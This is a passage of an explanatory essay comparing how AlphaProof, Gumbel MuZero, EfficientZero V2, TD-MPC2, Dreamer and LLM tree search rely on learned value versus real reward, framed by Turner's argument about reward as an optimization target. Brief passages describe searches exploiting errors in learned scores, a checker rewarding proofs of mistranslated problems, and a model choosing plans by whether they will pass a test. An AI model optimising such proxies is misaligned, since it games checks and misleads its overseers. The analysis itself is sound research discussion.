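| Gumbel MuZero | Learned model | No | Every leaf, with more weight in the final choice | Yes |
| EfficientZero V2 | Learned model | No | Every leaf | Yes |
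| TD-MPC2 | Learned model | No | The end of each imagined sequence | Yes |
| Dreamer | Learned model, in training only | No | The end of each imagined future, in training only | No |
| Llama2-7B with tree search | True rules (each step adds text) | Only if something can check the finished answer | Unfinished answers | Yes |

### Searching with the true rules

AlphaZero searches with exact rules, but it has to choose moves before its search reaches the end of the game, so the search relies mostly on learned value until the endgame.

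AlphaProof can usually wait longer before committing to an answer. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm and searches over proof steps in Lean, a formal language in which software can verify proofs. It can keep searching until Lean accepts a complete proof. At the 2024 Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, though DeepMind's systems needed up to three days for some problems.

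Checking AlphaProof's proofs in Lean limits the harm that a bad value estimate can do, because the estimate can't make Lean accept an invalid proof. If AlphaProof overrates an unfinished proof, it wastes time on that proof, and if it underrates one, it may miss the solution. AlphaZero, by contrast, may play into a position it overrates and lose.

However, real reward gives the search no guidance until a proof is complete. A 15-step proof with 10 plausible options at each step has 10¹⁵ possible sequences, and the network has to determine which few the search extends. DeepMind didn't say in its announcement how much of this guidance comes from value estimates and how much from the language model's suggestions.

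*AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on AlphaProof, describes one way AlphaProof's scoring differs from AlphaZero's. When a proof step splits a goal into several subgoals that all need proofs, the search passes back the score of the hardest one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a proof by induction has a base case at 0.95 and an inductive step at 0.30. The induction then scores 0.30, not the average of about 0.63. This makes sense because the proof fails if any subgoal can't be proved. But the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, just as the highest tends to be too high (the optimizer's curse), so the search may neglect some good steps.

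AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. It generated variations of each problem and reinforced the proofs it found for them until it could solve the original. So real reward kept changing the network's weights while AlphaProof worked on the problem, which doesn't happen in a MuZero with frozen weights.

Turner said he would accept reward as the optimization target if most of a system's optimization came from a tree search on reward itself. AlphaProof comes closer to this than AlphaZero does, because it can only submit a verified proof. It is less clear whether it meets Turner's condition, since finding that proof still depends mostly on the network. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren et al., 2025) describes a similar system, which combines tree search with a language model trained using Lean's verdicts as the reward.

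Even a perfect proof checker can reward a proof of the wrong statement. Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but if the translation is bad, that statement can differ from the intended problem. People translated the Olympiad problems by hand, but a version of Google's Gemini model automatically translated about a million problems for training. A valid proof of a mistranslated problem would have earned the same reward as any other valid proof.

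### Gumbel MuZero and EfficientZero V2

MuZero and Gumbel MuZero both predict the environment's rules and the results. Gumbel MuZero changes how the search picks actions, which gives learned value estimates more weight relative to the policy prior.

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka et al., 2022) shows that a very small search can do worse than following the prior. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the prior gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that samples actions from the prior earns 0.2 on average. A search that spends its two simulations on the two most probable actions never tries the third, so it earns 0.

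Gumbel MuZero instead samples the candidate actions from the prior without repeats. It adds random noise, called Gumbel noise, to the logarithm of each action's probability and keeps the actions with the highest totals. In the example, a draw of two actions includes the third action about 49% of the time, so a search that finds the better of the two earns about 0.49 on average.

With more simulations, the program uses *sequential halving*. It divides part of its budget equally among the candidates, drops the worse half, and repeats this until one action is left. It then plays that action instead of choosing by visit count. The comparison at each stage uses

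g(a) + log P(a) + (50 + N_max) · Q(a)

where g(a) is the noise and N_max is the visit count of the most-visited action. The multiplier follows the settings that Danihelka and colleagues give, and a smaller one would leave the prior more influence.

In the earlier example, action X has a score of 0.8 and a prior of 10%, and action Y has a score of 0.6 and a prior of 90%. After 50 simulations at a temperature of 1, ordinary MuZero plays Y 64% of the time. Gumbel MuZero gives each action 25 simulations and almost always plays X, because X's lead in score counts for 75 × 0.2, or 15, while Y's lead in the prior counts for log 9, or about 2.2.

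Danihelka and colleagues prove that their method does at least as well as the prior on average, provided the search evaluates actions correctly. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which adapts the method to continuous actions, also lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among its assumptions.

MuZero can't guarantee either. In the three-action example, suppose the network estimates the first action's value at 1.2 when its true value is 0, and estimates the other two correctly. The search then plays the first action whenever that action is drawn, and earns about 0.16 on average, less than the 0.2 it would earn by following the prior.

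Gumbel MuZero also trains the policy prior on the search's scores instead of its visit counts. For actions the search didn't try, it fills in an average value that relies on the value network, so learned value influences the prior's probability for every action.

In tests on Go, chess and Atari, Gumbel MuZero matched the best existing results, and it did much better than its predecessors when the search used few simulations. Danihelka and colleagues say AlphaZero's original search already works well with many simulations.

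*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended Gumbel search to robot control, where actions are continuous. At the root, the program draws some candidates from the current policy and others from a flattened version of it, so it also tries actions to which the policy gives low probability. This helps exploration but probably weakens the protection that a strong prior gives against overrated actions.

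EfficientZero V2 also makes the value network depend more on the model. The rewards in old experience came from an outdated policy, so for such data Wang and colleagues developed a value target that averages estimates from a new search. Each estimate adds predicted rewards to a learned value. With this target, real reward affects the value network only through the reward head, as it did when MuZero Unplugged learned robot control.

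Another loss term pushes each predicted hidden state toward the state computed from the next real observation. This addresses the mismatch that de Vries and colleagues found between these two kinds of state in MuZero.

EfficientZero V2 beat DreamerV3, then the latest Dreamer agent, on 50 of 66 tasks with 50,000 to 200,000 steps of experience. It evidently learned well from little data despite relying on imagined reward, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the value target.

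### TD-MPC2 and Dreamer

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) tests a planner on 104 control tasks with the same settings. The planner scores imagined sequences much as MuZero does but has no visit counts to dilute the scores, so its learned value strongly and directly influences its actions. Lin and colleagues found that this value is far too high on some tasks.

A Dreamer agent also combines predicted rewards with a learned value estimate, but it does so during training. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, training starts from a real situation in the agent's memory and runs the current policy forward inside the learned model. It adds up the predicted rewards, plus a value network's estimate of the rewards that would follow the end of the imagined future. It then adjusts the policy to increase this total.

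DreamerV3 imagines 15 steps ahead, which Wang and colleagues think may be too long because the model's errors may accumulate. Even with that many steps, at MuZero's Atari discount, the value network would account for about 96% of the return from a steady reward and predicted reward for the rest, so a Dreamer policy learns mostly from learned value.

Once training is over, a Dreamer agent's policy picks actions without using the value network. Replacing that network with random numbers wouldn't change the agent's behavior, but MuZero and TD-MPC2 would start choosing differently at once. Correcting the value network after training wouldn't help a Dreamer agent either. In the corridor with the moved prize, a policy that had learned to go right would keep going right until further training changed it.

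Turner's original argument fits Dreamer's policy better than MuZero's search, because reward, or a prediction of it, shapes Dreamer's policy but then plays no part in choosing an action. His 2023 note, however, excludes both. The distinction isn't sharp, since Hamrick and colleagues found that a trained MuZero can also act without searching, usually with little loss in performance.

Dreamer's model learns to reconstruct what the agent observes, so it may also contain information that MuZero's lacks. Suppose the covered console from the tidying example had stood in a different place each day during training. Dreamer's model would have to record the console's position to redraw the room, while MuZero's hidden state could leave it out. Reconstruction wouldn't fix the problem in the corridor example, though, because the prize was always in the same cell during training, and a model could learn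 to draw it there without recording its position.

### Language models that search with a learned value

A language model can also search. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) treated each line of a written solution as a move. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and Game24, in which the solver must combine four numbers to make 24.

They first trained Llama2-7B on worked solutions, then added a value network and trained it on up to 51 sampled solutions per problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so the value network learned to estimate the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer. They then compared an AlphaZero-style search with a Gumbel search at three budgets:

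| Problems | Search | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | AlphaZero-style | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K | Gumbel | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game24 | AlphaZero-style | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game24 | Gumbel | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

The AlphaZero-style search got worse with more computation. At the large budget on GSM8K, it was about as accurate as writing 32 separate solutions and picking the one with the highest value, which reached 53.4% accuracy with about a fifth as much text.

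It would be easy to blame the value network, but both searches used the same one. When Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the failures, they found that the AlphaZero-style search spent too many of its visits on a few lines and ignored better alternatives. Sequential halving forces the search to compare several candidates equally, and removing it cost the Gumbel version 4.7 percentage points in a separate test on GSM8K. The way a search uses its value estimates can therefore matter as much as the estimates themselves. (Llama2-7B dates from 2023, so the accuracies say little about current models.)

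The paper describes a search that uses the task's reward when it reaches a finished solution. This reward can come from fixed rules or a trained reward model. Simple arithmetic can check a Game24 solution, but checking a GSM8K answer requires knowing the right one, so on new problems the search would have to use a learned score even at the end.

Other experiments do point to the scores. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared repeated sampling with *beam search*. Beam search extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only those that a learned *verifier* rates highest. One of their verifiers estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, so it is a value network. They counted a problem as solved if any of the finished solutions was correct.

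Beam search with the value-like verifier usually did better with one finished solution per problem, but it did worse with 32. The gap was largest where accurate guidance would have been most useful. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, beam search went from 7 percentage points ahead with one solution to 24 behind with 32. When that level was left out of training, it went from 1 point ahead to 33 behind.

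Yu and colleagues traced between 77% and 89% of this search's failures to steps where it discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer, because the verifier had ranked them too low. Repeated sampling never discards partial solutions, so it can't fail this way.

Their measure favours repeated sampling because it leaves out the step of choosing which of 32 different answers to trust. That choice might require the same flawed verifier unless a checker such as Lean is available, in which case one correct attempt is enough and discarding good attempts early is a real disadvantage.

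*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) reports more mixed results. Beam search remained competitive on MATH, probably because its verifier had been trained on similar problems. Adding random noise to the verifier's scores hurt beam search more than it hurt a method that kept some randomness in its choices, especially on the SciQA benchmark.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, concludes from such results that tree search works best when something can reliably verify the final answer. In mathematics and programming, it often improves on ordinary generation by 10–40%. When the learned scores are only weakly related to correctness, a larger search exploits their errors and can do worse.

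### How most language models learn from reward

Most language models don't search like this, in training or in use. Published reinforcement learning methods for language models in 2026 still rely mainly on policy gradients, though the leading companies don't disclose their full training procedures.

Another participant in the discussion between Turner and Gwern argued that it had been understandable to imagine future AI as an explicit reward optimizer. The most celebrated systems of the mid-2010s were AlphaGo and deep Q-networks, which learn a value for each available action and normally take the action with the highest value. The commenter described both as containing a component that searches for actions that maximise "some learned objective". The commenter added that nearly everyone turned out to use variants of policy gradients for leading language models instead.

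The phrase "learned objective" is compatible with Turner's view of AlphaZero, because a learned objective can differ from reward. But policy gradients don't even require a learned objective.

One popular variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no value network. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The original method also divides these numbers by their spread. The update then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

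The average of 0.25 does the job of PPO's value network, but it comes from real rewards, and the program discards it after the update. (PPO's value network is likewise only a training aid.)

These models have no v̂ that ranks possible continuations, so the argument about value networks doesn't transfer directly to them. There are no errors in v̂ for a search to exploit, and it makes no sense to ask whether v̂ tracks reward or a proxy. Turner's original argument, which is about policies, applies instead. If someone adds a search with a learned value, as Ugadiarov and colleagues did, the question about the value network applies again.

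The same commenter also warned against the opposite mistake of assuming that policy gradients can never produce a system that optimises. A language model can compare several plans in its written reasoning and choose the one it predicts will pass a test. It would then be ranking plans by predicted reward, much as MuZero does, but the policy would have learned this skill in training without a separate loss, like MuZero's value loss, that fits its predictions to observed returns.
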